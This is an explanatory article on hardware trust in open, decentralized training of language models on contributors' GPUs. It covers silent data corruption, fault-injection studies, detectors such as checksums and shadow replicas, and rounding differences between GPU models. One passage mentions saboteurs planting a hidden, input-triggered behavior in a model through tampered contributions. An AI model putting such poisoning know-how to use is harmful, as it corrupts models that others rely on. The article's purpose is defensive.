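# Hardware trust in decentralized AI training on consumer GPUs

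## Training on machines the operator does not own

Decentralized training builds a single AI model on many computers that have different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. Companies usually train large models in data centers, where one firm runs thousands of identical graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) joined by purpose-built high-speed links. A decentralized run has an operator, the person or group that organizes the training and wants a sound model from it, and contributors, outside parties who lend their own machines. Some operators choose their contributors by hand. In an open run, strangers may join, subject at most to automatic entry checks.

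The operator of an open run cannot bench-test these machines or physically secure them, and receives only numbers over a network connection. Hardware trust is the question of what reason the operator has to believe those numbers are correct.

Open training runs are still small. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, which at least 70 participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Each participant was expected to provide at least eight B200s, which are Nvidia GPUs built for data centers rather than homes. Home hardware played a larger part in Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained with 330 contributor machines over 40 days and described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025)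 estimates that the largest decentralized runs of the time used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what the largest commercial models took. Covenant-72B falls within that range, at roughly 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

Nobody has a good count of the home GPUs that could join. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* gives one of the firmer figures, reporting that the rental platform Salad lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, though its customers use them to run trained models, not to train new ones. Estimates of idle hardware are much less precise. In coverage of the start-up FAR Labs, HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* gives 3 billion idle GPUs worldwide, while HackerNoon's *FAR Labs launches distributed compute network for AI inference* gives more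 than 100 million idle consumer GPUs. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, may be a better yardstick. By Epoch AI's figures, it peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 270 times the average rate of Pluralis-8B.

### One training step

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token of a text. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, called activations, with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

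The loss measures how bad those probabilities were. For a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.7 if *p* was one half, about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally comes the update. In its simplest form it is

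$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

where θ stands for all the weights, *g* for the gradient and η for a small step size. In practice most operators use an optimizer such as AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

Pluralis-8B took 60,000 such steps. Each started from the weights the previous one produced, so an error in one step carries into all later steps. Training can absorb a fair amount of this noise, because later gradients are computed from the disturbed weights and still push toward a lower loss. However, training does not tend to remove an error that leaves the loss unchanged.

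### Sharing a run by data

The simplest way to divide the work is to give every machine a full copy of the model (a replica) and a different share of the text. Each replica computes a gradient, the machines average their gradients, and all of them apply the same update. Home internet is far too slow for this when the model is large. Epoch AI calculated that with a 671-billion-parameter model and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one update would take about 8 days and the full run would take 5,000 years.

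So operators let the replicas work alone for longer. Each takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own and then sends the total change in its weights, the pseudo-gradient:

$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r^{(H)}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_r$$

Here θ is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_r^(H) is contributor *r*'s model after *H* steps, *R* is the number of contributors in the average, and α is a second step size.

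In Covenant-72B, *H* was 30. A contributor downloaded a share of the text, computed for about 20 minutes, and uploaded a compressed pseudo-gradient that kept only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, each rounded to two bits. A local buffer kept the remainder for later rounds. The contributor then downloaded the files of the other selected contributors, at most 20 in all, and applied the average.

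This arrangement gives the operator very little to inspect. At the run's batch size, each upload summarized training on at least 30 × 192 × 2,048 tokens, nearly 12 million, and included no intermediate results. If a GPU made an error in the third of the 30 steps, the remaining 27 built on it, and the operator received only the total change from all 30. Averaging dilutes one bad upload among as many as 20, but every replica applies the average, so no machine that follows the protocol keeps an unaffected copy of the model.

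Sharing by data also requires a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model take up 144 gigabytes, and gradients and optimizer state need more. An RTX 4090, a popular gaming card, has 24 gigabytes.

### Sharing a run by layers

Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory limit by cutting the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and putting one stage on each machine. Agora, the system the company Pluralis Research built for Pluralis-8B, split the model into seven stages. Contributors could serve only the middle five, each of which held four of the model's 32 blocks of layers.

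Programs called trainers, which hold no weights, pass activations and gradients between stages. In the forward pass, a contributor's machine receives activations from the previous stage, runs them through its four blocks and returns new activations. Later the trainer sends the same input again, together with a gradient from the next stage. The machine repeats its forward computation, backpropagates through its blocks and returns a gradient for the previous stage. It keeps the gradients of its own weights. Once the machines in a stage have together processed 2,048 text sequences, each updates its own weights.

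For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, the activations passed between two stages come to 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at the 200 megabits per second that Agora required. Avraham and colleagues cut this traffic about a hundredfold without further loss by building the model so that these activations always lie in a small subspace.

Several machines serve each stage as replicas, and their weights drift apart because each machine updates on its own. To limit the drift, they average a rotating 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Contributors send their values for those weights to machines that Pluralis runs and get back the difference from the average.

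A contributor's errors can leave its machine in the activations it sends, the gradients it returns, and the weights it submits for averaging. Errors in the activations and returned gradients affect other people's machines within seconds. A healthy card in the next stage will compute a correct gradient from a wrong input and show no sign of a fault. The gradients of the contributor's own weights never leave its machine, so the operator can learn about them only if the contributor chooses to report something.

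### Consumer and data-center cards

The cards in these machines were built for different jobs. The comparison below covers Nvidia's two top gaming cards of recent years and the H100, a widely used data-center card.

| | RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 GB and 32 GB | 80 GB in the common version |
| Error correction | 4090: a driver setting, normally off. 5090: inside the memory chips | On by default, with protection for caches and registers too |
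| Testing after sale | Whatever the owner does | Regular diagnostics in a well-run fleet |
| Cooling and clock speed | Owner's case and fans; owner can overclock | Engineered server cooling; fixed operating limits |
| Trusted execution environment | No | Yes |

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits beside the data that let the hardware detect flipped bits. The usual scheme corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two. The effect of a flip depends on the bit's position. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, flipping the last bit of a number changes it by less than one percent, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

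ECC protects only stored numbers, so it does not catch a wrong product from a faulty multiplier. It also has to cover all the memory in use. Agora keeps the master copy of the weights and the optimizer state in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory, and ordinary desktop memory usually lacks full ECC. Where ECC is a driver setting, the machine's owner decides whether to turn it on.

Data-center GPUs also fail. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from GPU or memory faults. Meta could replace a suspect card and restart from a saved copy. However, a gamer whose card occasionally miscalculates may see one miscolored pixel for a sixtieth of a second, and has no reason to investigate.

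Cooling and clock speed also affect whether a GPU computes correctly. Its circuits need time to settle on a result, and the manufacturer sets the clock speed and voltage to leave a margin. Overclocking or lowering the voltage to save power reduces that margin, and heat can reduce it further. Often the card crashes, which makes the fault obvious, but a card near its limit can keep running and occasionally return a wrong value.

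A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data from being read or altered, even by the machine's owner. It is the only item in the table that addresses dishonest owners more than accidental faults, and consumer GPUs don't have one.

Not every contributor to an open run uses a home gaming PC. Only 55% of the contributor machines in Pluralis-8B had an RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-center card, and the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory. These machines look much more like rented or institutional servers than home PCs. The contributor may control the software on such a server while a hosting company, unknown to the operator, controls the building.

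### When the owner is a stranger

Data-center security is mostly designed to protect a trusted owner from outside attackers. In an open training run, the owner of a machine may be the attacker, in which case most ordinary defenses protect the attacker.

An owner with full control of the software can replace the training program with an altered one, change the driver, copy whatever is in memory, and falsify the temperatures and error counts the machine reports. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged channel into a contributor's machine and must rely on what the machines publish. Agora's program shuts itself down after a GPU failure or when it finds invalid values in a gradient. This is a useful safeguard against broken hardware when the owner is honest, but any owner can delete it.

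An owner with physical access can also attach probes to the wires between chips, deliberately vary the voltage, or swap one card for another after an entry check. Signatures and encryption on the network connection do not help against any of these attacks. A valid signature shows which key signed a result and that nobody changed it in transit, but it does not show how the machine arrived at the result or whether it did the work at all.

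Participants' identities are also hard to establish. Lidin and colleagues counted participants by their blockchain registrations, but because registrations can change hands, they could report only "at least 70". One person may also hold several registrations, and agreement among ten machines is weak evidence if they all have the same owner.

Covenant-72B rewarded contributors for useful work, and Agora's public dashboard ranked them by contribution. Rewards attract more hardware, but they also give people who have no wish to harm the model a reason to fake results.

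### What the operator needs from a machine

Security engineers usually separate three goals, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

Integrity means that the machine ran the agreed computation on the agreed data and returned the unaltered output. It is the main goal for an operator who wants a sound model.

Confidentiality, which means keeping the weights and training data secret, matters much more in some runs than in others. There was almost nothing to keep secret in the Covenant-72B run, since every participant held the whole model, the main training text came from the public web, and the team released the weights. Pluralis intends Agora to prevent any contributor from ever holding all the weights, so that a model's value stays with the network that trained it. But a contributor can still read the weights of the stage on its own machine, and contributors from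 all five middle stages could pool 20 of the 32 blocks.

Availability means that machines stay online. Open runs handle departures fairly well by having spare machines. Contributor machines left Pluralis-8B 607 times, counting repeat departures, but its speed mostly held steady. Departures are easy to notice, unlike wrong numbers from a machine that stays online.

### Four causes of a wrong result

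Suppose that a contributor's result differs from what the operator expected. There are four main explanations, and they call for different responses.

The first is an unintended hardware fault, such as a flipped bit, a defective circuit or an overheated card, that produced a wrong value. When the fault raises no error, engineers call it silent data corruption (SDC). The owner may be honest and would probably want to know about the fault. The sensible response is to discard the result and take the machine out of the run until someone has tested it.

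Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a card adds up a long list affects the last digits of the total. Two healthy cards of different models can therefore produce slightly different results from the same work. These rounding differences are not errors, and an operator who expels machines for them will expel good ones. The operator should instead decide how large a difference to accept.

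A contributor who wants credit without doing all the work might copy someone else's upload, process less text than agreed, or compute at lower precision than the run requires. The upload has to look plausible but take less work than honest training, so the operator can remove the motive to cheat with a check that takes as much work to fool as the training itself. In Covenant-72B, for instance, an automatic validator took a sample of the contributors and tested whether their uploads improved the model more on their assigned text than on other text, as real training on that text should.

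A saboteur may want to ruin the run or plant a hidden behavior that appears only on certain inputs. Extra work is a weak deterrent, because a saboteur may be willing to do all the honest work and more, then choose an altered result that passes the known checks. Removing the machine may not be enough. The operator may also have to restore a version of the model from before the attack, if they can tell when it began.

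The operator often cannot tell from a single result whether a discrepancy comes from rounding, a faulty card, or deliberate tampering. A saboteur can keep each change within the allowance for rounding, and a cheat who gets caught can blame a bad card. The operator therefore has to look for patterns by checking whether the discrepancy returns when the same machine repeats the work, whether other cards of the same model show it, and whether it keeps pushing the model in one direction.

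## Faulty chips that give wrong results without an error

Many hardware faults never affect a result, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. In other cases, error-correcting memory repairs the value and the run continues, or the hardware detects an error it cannot repair and flags it. In silent data corruption, the output is wrong and the hardware reports nothing.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division, which comes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, also lists crashes, in which a program ends abnormally. Engineers learn of crashes and detected errors immediately.

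Silent corruption can cause a crash later. In one ByteDance run, a faulty GPU made an error while the program was assigning tokens to parts of the model. A few lines further on, the program crashed because two arrays had different sizes. The error message looked like the result of a software bug, but the code at that point was correct. So when a contributor's program crashes, the operator cannot assume that everything the machine sent before the crash was right.

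### Why a faulty card can pass its tests

A transient fault happens once. For example, a particle from a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a circuit, but the next calculation comes out right. An attacker can also flip bits on purpose. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect, such as a wire stuck at 0. The wire still gives the right value when that value should be 0, so the fault causes errors only with some inputs. An intermittent fault also comes from a physical defect, but it appears only under certain operating conditions.

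*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces many intermittent faults to timing. A damaged or worn transistor switches a little late, which uses up part of the manufacturer's timing margin. The result may still be right when the chip is cool and lightly loaded, but wrong once heavy load lowers the supply voltage and heats the chip. The defect may have slipped through factory testing or developed with age.

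Zheng and colleagues examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before installation caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months of installation, and 40% around a year after it. The vendor's analysis suggested that wear was the cause, with heavy use slowly changing the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Standard stress tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication, missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Many faults depended on the exact operation and data. One GPU got 32-bit matrix products wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its errors averaged less than 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts looked the same as on healthy cards.

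Repeating the work did not quickly reveal the cause either. ByteDance's engineers restarted one training run ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in the first two attempts, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in the fifth and sixth, but at different steps. A software bug would normally appear at the same step each time.

These were well-maintained data-center cards supported by an engineering team. A home GPU with a similar defect could pass an entry test, report normal temperatures, and train for weeks before anyone suspected a problem.

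### Fifteen faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 15 faulty nodes (servers that each hold several accelerators), which a cloud provider had withdrawn because they gave wrong results in tests. The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data. The XLA compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy nodes gave results that were identical to the last bit, and any difference within a pair came from a fault.

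The paper does not name the accelerators and describes them only as machine-learning chips programmed through XLA, but three of its four authors worked at Amazon. The results may not apply to Nvidia's gaming cards, which have different circuits and a different testing history.

In their most detailed comparison, the researchers separately checked the two parts of each layer: attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward, which processes each position on its own. After each part, they compared the faulty node's values with a healthy node's, then overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy ones so that errors could not build up. Three of the faulty nodes made no errors in this setup. On the worst node, an average of 2.9% of the values leaving the attention part were wrong. Other nodes had far fewer wrong values, but some of those were off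 by more than 100 times the correct value. The errors tended to come in bursts.

For the next comparison, Ma and colleagues let errors build up through a whole training step of a model the size of Llama 3 8B, then restored the correct weights before the next step. They measured the worst error over all steps *j* as

$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

where *g* is the healthy node's gradient, *g′* is the faulty node's, and the double bars stand for the norm, or overall length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The highest figure for any node was 5.1%, and 12 of the 15 stayed below 2%.

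Finally, Ma and colleagues let the faulty nodes train for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss curves were nearly identical to those of the healthy nodes, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy nodes' weights. One node made no errors until about step 450, then began to drift quickly. Nodes with very different numbers of errors drifted at similar speeds. They concluded that faults mainly start the divergence, which then grows because training is sensitive to small changes.

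Different weights do not necessarily make a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the models from 14 of the 15 faulty nodes disagreed with the healthy node's model on at most 6.2% of answers. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 6.7% of answers.

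The remaining node, Node 6, ended with zero accuracy on CosmosQA and RACE, another reading test. The healthy node scored 91% and 87%, respectively. In the CosmosQA run, Node 6's loss jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover. The loss on two other nodes jumped midway, and they ended with normal scores. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an IEEE Micro article that used faulty hardware too, also found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was.

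The experiment probably understates how often these nodes err in normal use, because pausing to compare values kept the chips less busy. Node 14 hardly erred in the finest comparison but had gradient errors at every step when there were fewer pauses. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two of their GPUs, whose error rates fell when engineers added heavy monitoring.

### Deliberately injected faults

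Faulty machines are rare, and researchers cannot choose when or where they fail, so several groups have trained small models on working hardware and corrupted values on purpose during training.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix-multiply instructions on one L40S, a card that some Pluralis-8B contributors also had. The inputs were in bfloat16 (BF16), which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set the number's scale, and seven bits for its digits. In 1,000 steps of training a 60-million-parameter model, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss. The backward pass was much more fragile than the forward pass. Errors there raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity.

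The damage to training depended heavily on how often errors occurred. For one fault location, Altenbernd and colleagues measured a final loss of 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.33 with faults at one step in a hundred. With faults at one step in a thousand, the loss was 4.30, the same as without faults.

Tyagi and colleagues found a similar threshold in a much larger experiment. They first simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed only the patterns that the chip's own protections would miss, during 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models on 16 H100s. Each run had one faulty GPU. The models' final quality was indistinguishable from normal when the fault affected up to 1% of training steps, and it began to decline at 5%.

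Overall, 57% to 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some of the others finished training without crashing but produced very poor models. With 16-bit (FP16) numbers and a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

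The number format changed how runs failed. For the smaller model, Tyagi and colleagues report the following outcomes:

| Format | Run crashed | Run finished with altered quality |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 41.9% | 0.5% |

For an operator, a crash is usually the better outcome, because it is visible.

The harm an error does also depends on where it occurs. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because the 16 GPUs averaged those gradients. Errors in activations, or in the gradients passed from layer to layer, spread through the faulty GPU's later calculations before any averaging. The machines that trained Pluralis-8B sent each other these activations and layer-to-layer gradients.

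In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors inside the layers of two models with about 130 million parameters each. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 values in the output of one component and flipped four random bits in each value. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which parts of the text attention draws on. These errors barely changed the loss when they happened, while errors in most other components caused larger jumps that faded. An alarm based on the loss will therefore tend to miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

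Real faults may look quite different from random bit flips. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU at the level of individual logic gates, fixing one signal at a time to 0 or 1. Over three million simulator-hours and 63 small test programs, they collected 600 million wrong values. About half were zeros, and only 1.01% were infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity). Among the rest, less than 40% were single-bit flips, and the exponent bits were the least affected.

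The share of zeros could be lower in a training run. The test programs' output memory started as zeros, so a fault that stopped a result from being written left a zero. In training, the same fault could leave an old value, which would look more plausible.

Fault injection lets researchers repeat the same fault in many places and compare each run with a fault-free copy. It cannot show how often real cards fail or what triggers the failures, because the researchers choose the fault rate. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rate as a stress test, well above the rates reported for large training runs. The models tested are also far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, and the injected faults, unlike real ones, do not depend on heat or load.

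Studies of real and simulated faults also leave some doubt about whether drifting weights harm a model. Ma and colleagues found that drift had about as much effect as reshuffling the training data. Tyagi and colleagues found that even models with normal-looking perplexity scored lower on two language tests, although models of that size (355 million parameters) do poorly on such tests anyway.

### What averaging can absorb

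Suppose that 15 replicas compute gradients of about equal norm, and that one of them has the worst error Ma and colleagues measured, 5.1%. Averaging divides the error by 15:

$$\frac{0.051}{15} = 0.0034 = 0.34\%$$

This assumes that the average gradient is about as long as each replica's own. Gradients from different text partly cancel, so the average is usually shorter and the relative error somewhat larger. If the gradients pointed in completely unrelated directions, the relative error would be 0.051/√15, or 1.3%, which is still small.

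Neither of the usual safeguards would react. Every value is finite, so a check for infinities and NaN passes. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit τ, is

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

With τ = 1 and a norm of 2, clipping halves both the correct part and the error, so the relative error stays at 0.34%.

Now suppose instead that one value in one replica's gradient is 0.01 and its top exponent bit flips. In BF16, 0.01 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁷. The format stores the exponent with 127 added, so the stored number is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11111000, which is 248 and stands for an exponent of 121:

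$$1.28 \times 2^{121} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{36}$$

Averaging gives practically no protection, because dividing by 15 still leaves 2.3 × 10³⁵. The individual values pass the check again, because BF16 can represent finite numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

The effect of clipping depends on how the software calculates the norm. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, squaring 2.3 × 10³⁵ overflows to infinity. The scaling factor τ/∞ is then zero, so every gradient from all 15 replicas becomes zero. Altenbernd and colleagues observed this collapse in their single-GPU experiments. The optimizer then updates the weights using only its running average of past gradients. Checking the norm, rather than the values, would have caught the problem.

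If the software calculates the norm in a number format with a wider range, clipping shrinks the wrong value to about 1 and every other value to almost zero. The step then makes a large change to one weight and loses the work of all the replicas. Clipping each replica's gradient before averaging is safer because only one fifteenth of the step's work is lost.

Without clipping, AdamW would square the huge value for its running average of squared gradients. That average would become infinite, and the affected weight would stop learning. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely when they turned clipping off.

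Top-exponent flips are probably rare, judging by Tung and colleagues' simulations. The 5.1% figure also applies to only a single step, after which the researchers restored the correct weights, but errors in Covenant-72B could build up over the 30 steps before each upload.

### Detectors, and who runs them

A checksum can test a result with much less computation than doing the work twice. To check a matrix product *C* = *AB*, the machine adds up each row of *C*, then calculates the same sums again by multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*. A large difference between the two sets of sums means that something went wrong.

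Ma and colleagues added this test to the matrix products on their faulty nodes, and it raised frequent alarms on only one of them. Many errors were smaller than the test's allowance for rounding. The extra work also kept the chips less busy, and some faults may have occurred outside the matrix products. In BF16 the test raised false alarms on healthy nodes, so the researchers had to run it in slower 32-bit arithmetic.

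Other detectors watch the training run as a whole. Altenbernd and colleagues track *u*, the typical size of the optimizer's changes in whichever group of weights is changing most. The alarm goes off when

$$|u_t - u_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where *μ* is the average change in *u* early in training, α sets the sensitivity, and Δ*G* is any rise in the gradient norm since the last step. A sudden rise in the norm lowers the bar. The alarm also goes off if the norm is not finite. The machine then discards the step and repeats it.

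In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, injected faults raised the final loss by about 0.1, which set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps out of 10,000. Repeating the steps that set off the alarm returned the loss to normal. However, Altenbernd and colleagues switched off the faults during each repeat, so this is a best-case result for the method.

Xia and colleagues compared several detectors under the same faults. They injected errors 813 times during 814 steps of training a one-billion-parameter Llama model, corrupting either 10 or 100,000 values each time. One of the detectors, ATTNChecker, is an earlier method that adds checksums to attention. Their own detector, TrainSDC, computes queries and keys twice, compares the size of other activations across GPUs, and rescales gradients so that bit flips tend to shrink them.

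| Detector | Rise in final loss, 10 values | Rise in final loss, 100,000 values | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | Training failed | None |
| Jump in loss | 0.017 | 0.115 | Almost none |
| Infinity or NaN | 0.017 | 0.118 | Almost none |
| ATTNChecker | 0.018 | 0.107 | 7.7% |
| Update size, from Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.011 | 0.005 | 12.1% |
| TrainSDC, from Xia and colleagues | Almost zero | 0.001 | 1.7% |

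The low-overhead alarms kept the run going under heavy corruption but did not help with light corruption. TrainSDC performed best, but it was tested on faults its designers chose, and it too flagged and repeated steps that had no faults. Altenbernd and colleagues measured only about 1% overhead for their own detector, so the 12.1% may partly reflect how Xia and colleagues implemented it.

Ma and colleagues suspect that repeating the computation is the only reliable test. They propose a shadow replica, a spare machine that picks one of the other replicas at each step, computes the same gradient from the same inputs, and compares the results. This requires only one extra machine, but it checks only one replica per step. If one of 15 replicas has a fault that appears in 1% of its steps, the shadow would catch it on average once every 1,500 steps.

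ByteDance uses a related method after something has gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, replays recent steps on two groups of GPUs with identical inputs and compares short fingerprints of the results, which slows the replay by about 3%. It has dealt with 40 incidents. In another ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) aim to catch corruption while training continues. They argue that earlier methods add too much overhead or miss too many errors for this.

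In an open run, the contributor's own machine would have to run many of these tests. Most of them are still somewhat useful if the owner is honest. A card with a rare fault can usually still detect an infinity or a sudden jump in the loss. Repeating a step on the same card and comparing the results works well for transient faults and fairly well for intermittent ones, since the error may not return. A permanent defect can produce the same wrong answer twice, in which case the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

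The self-tests prove nothing if the owner is dishonest, because the owner can report a pass without running them. TrainSDC's comparison across GPUs has the same weakness, because each machine reports its own activation sizes.

The operator can still check uploads on a trusted machine for invalid values and extreme norms. This would catch the 3.4 × 10³⁶ in the example, but not the 5.1% error. A shadow replica can catch both if the operator trusts it and can supply the inputs without relying on the suspect machine. This method also requires healthy machines to agree exactly, or closely enough for an error to stand out. ByteDance achieves exact agreement by controlling all the software and the order of every sum. Exact agreement is harder to achieve in an open run with a mixture of GPU models.

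### How often consumer cards fail

The best-known measurements on volunteers' GPUs come from an old study, *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (Haque and Pande, 2009), which ran a memory test on more than 20,000 Nvidia cards belonging to Folding@home volunteers. The test wrote patterns of bits to part of the card's memory, usually 64 megabytes, and read them back. It also ran calculations designed to reveal errors in the processor.

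Two-thirds of the cards that completed at least 300,000 rounds of testing made at least one error. A typical card in this group failed about one round in 50,000. At one to five seconds per round, that is roughly one failure every 14 to 69 hours of continuous testing. About 2% of cards failed more than one round in 10,000, which suggests defective hardware.

The generation of the chip mattered most. About 90% of cards with the newer GT200 chip showed no errors, and the rest had error rates about a tenth of what was typical for the whole group. Overclocking and time of day, which Haque and Pande used as a stand-in for room temperature, explained very little of the difference between cards. Both measures were rough, because the researchers could see the processor's clock speed but not the memory's, and a card inside a hot case may be hot at any hour. In a separate test, raising the memory clock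 on one card did cause errors.

Haque and Pande also tested cards in rooms with controlled temperature and reliable power. One consumer card and eight Tesla cards, built for computing rather than graphics, made no errors. The result for the single consumer card is weak evidence, since a third of the volunteers' cards made no errors either. If Teslas failed as often as the volunteers' cards, the chance of all eight making no errors would be about 1 in 6,600. The Teslas may have been better made, or the controlled temperature and reliable power may have helped.

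These figures cannot be used as the error rate of the RTX 4090 or 5090, because those cards have very different memory and processors. The training studies from 2025 and 2026 don't provide an error rate for these cards either, because they used data-center hardware or simulations of it.

Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions of its Llama 3 run to silent corruption. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, that is about one per 400 GPU-years. If consumer cards had the same rate, a rough estimate for 330 machines with one GPU each, running for 40 days as in Pluralis-8B, would be 0.09 such events. The true number could be much higher, because Meta's cards were professionally maintained and its count includes only corruption that stopped the job and that engineers traced.

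## Why healthy GPUs of different models disagree

A contributor's work is harder to compare with a shadow replica's when the two use different GPU models. Computers round almost every number they calculate, and different models round at different points in the calculation.

### Rounding depends on the order

FP32, the common 32-bit format, is floating-point like BF16, with an exponent that sets each number's scale. It keeps 24 significant binary digits, so the gaps between neighboring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Around 100,000,000 the gap is 8, so FP32 can represent 100,000,000 and 100,000,008 but nothing in between.

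After each addition, the hardware rounds the result to a number it can represent. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of the terms changes the answer:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Ordinary addition is associative, which means that the grouping of the terms does not matter. Floating-point addition is not. Each single step is still very accurate:

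$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le 2^{-24}$$

Here fl(*a* + *b*) is the rounded result and δ is the relative error, at most about 6 parts in 100 million. The result in the example is badly wrong because the two large numbers cancel, so the correct answer is just the small term, which rounding has already removed.

Training consists largely of long sums. Every entry in a matrix product is the sum of hundreds or thousands of smaller products, and a GPU that adds them in a different order will often get different last digits.

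### Where the cards differ

A GPU divides a long sum among parallel threads and then combines their partial sums. GPU models have different numbers of processing units and different cache sizes, so software divides the work differently to keep each GPU busy (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the order of summation as the main cause of disagreement. In some operations, threads add to a shared total as they finish, so even one card can give two different answers to the same problem.

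The matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, have their own arithmetic that software cannot change. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *HAWKEYE*, worked out its details by feeding the units chosen numbers. For 16-bit inputs, the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, keeping 24 binary digits. The later Hopper generation (which includes the H100) adds all 16 products at once and keeps 25 digits. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

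Software adds more variation. Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses among many kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) according to the size of the matrices. Other software times hundreds of versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. A compiler may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Yang and colleagues point out that the graphics driver sometimes does the last stage of compiling when a program loads, so a driver update can change the results of an unchanged program. Two contributors with identical RTX 4090s could therefore get different results if only one of them has updated the driver.

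The deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most widely used training software, does not solve this problem because its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, also states that no routine guarantees bit-for-bit identical results across GPU generations, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026).

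Badash and colleagues give an example with four products: 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The correct sum is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

The order of addition alone could produce both answers. Near 65,504, neighboring FP32 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.001 to a number that large has no effect. A card that adds the first two terms, then the last two, and then combines the totals gets 0. A card that cancels the large terms first keeps both small ones and gets 0.002. A card that adds from left to right gets 0.001.

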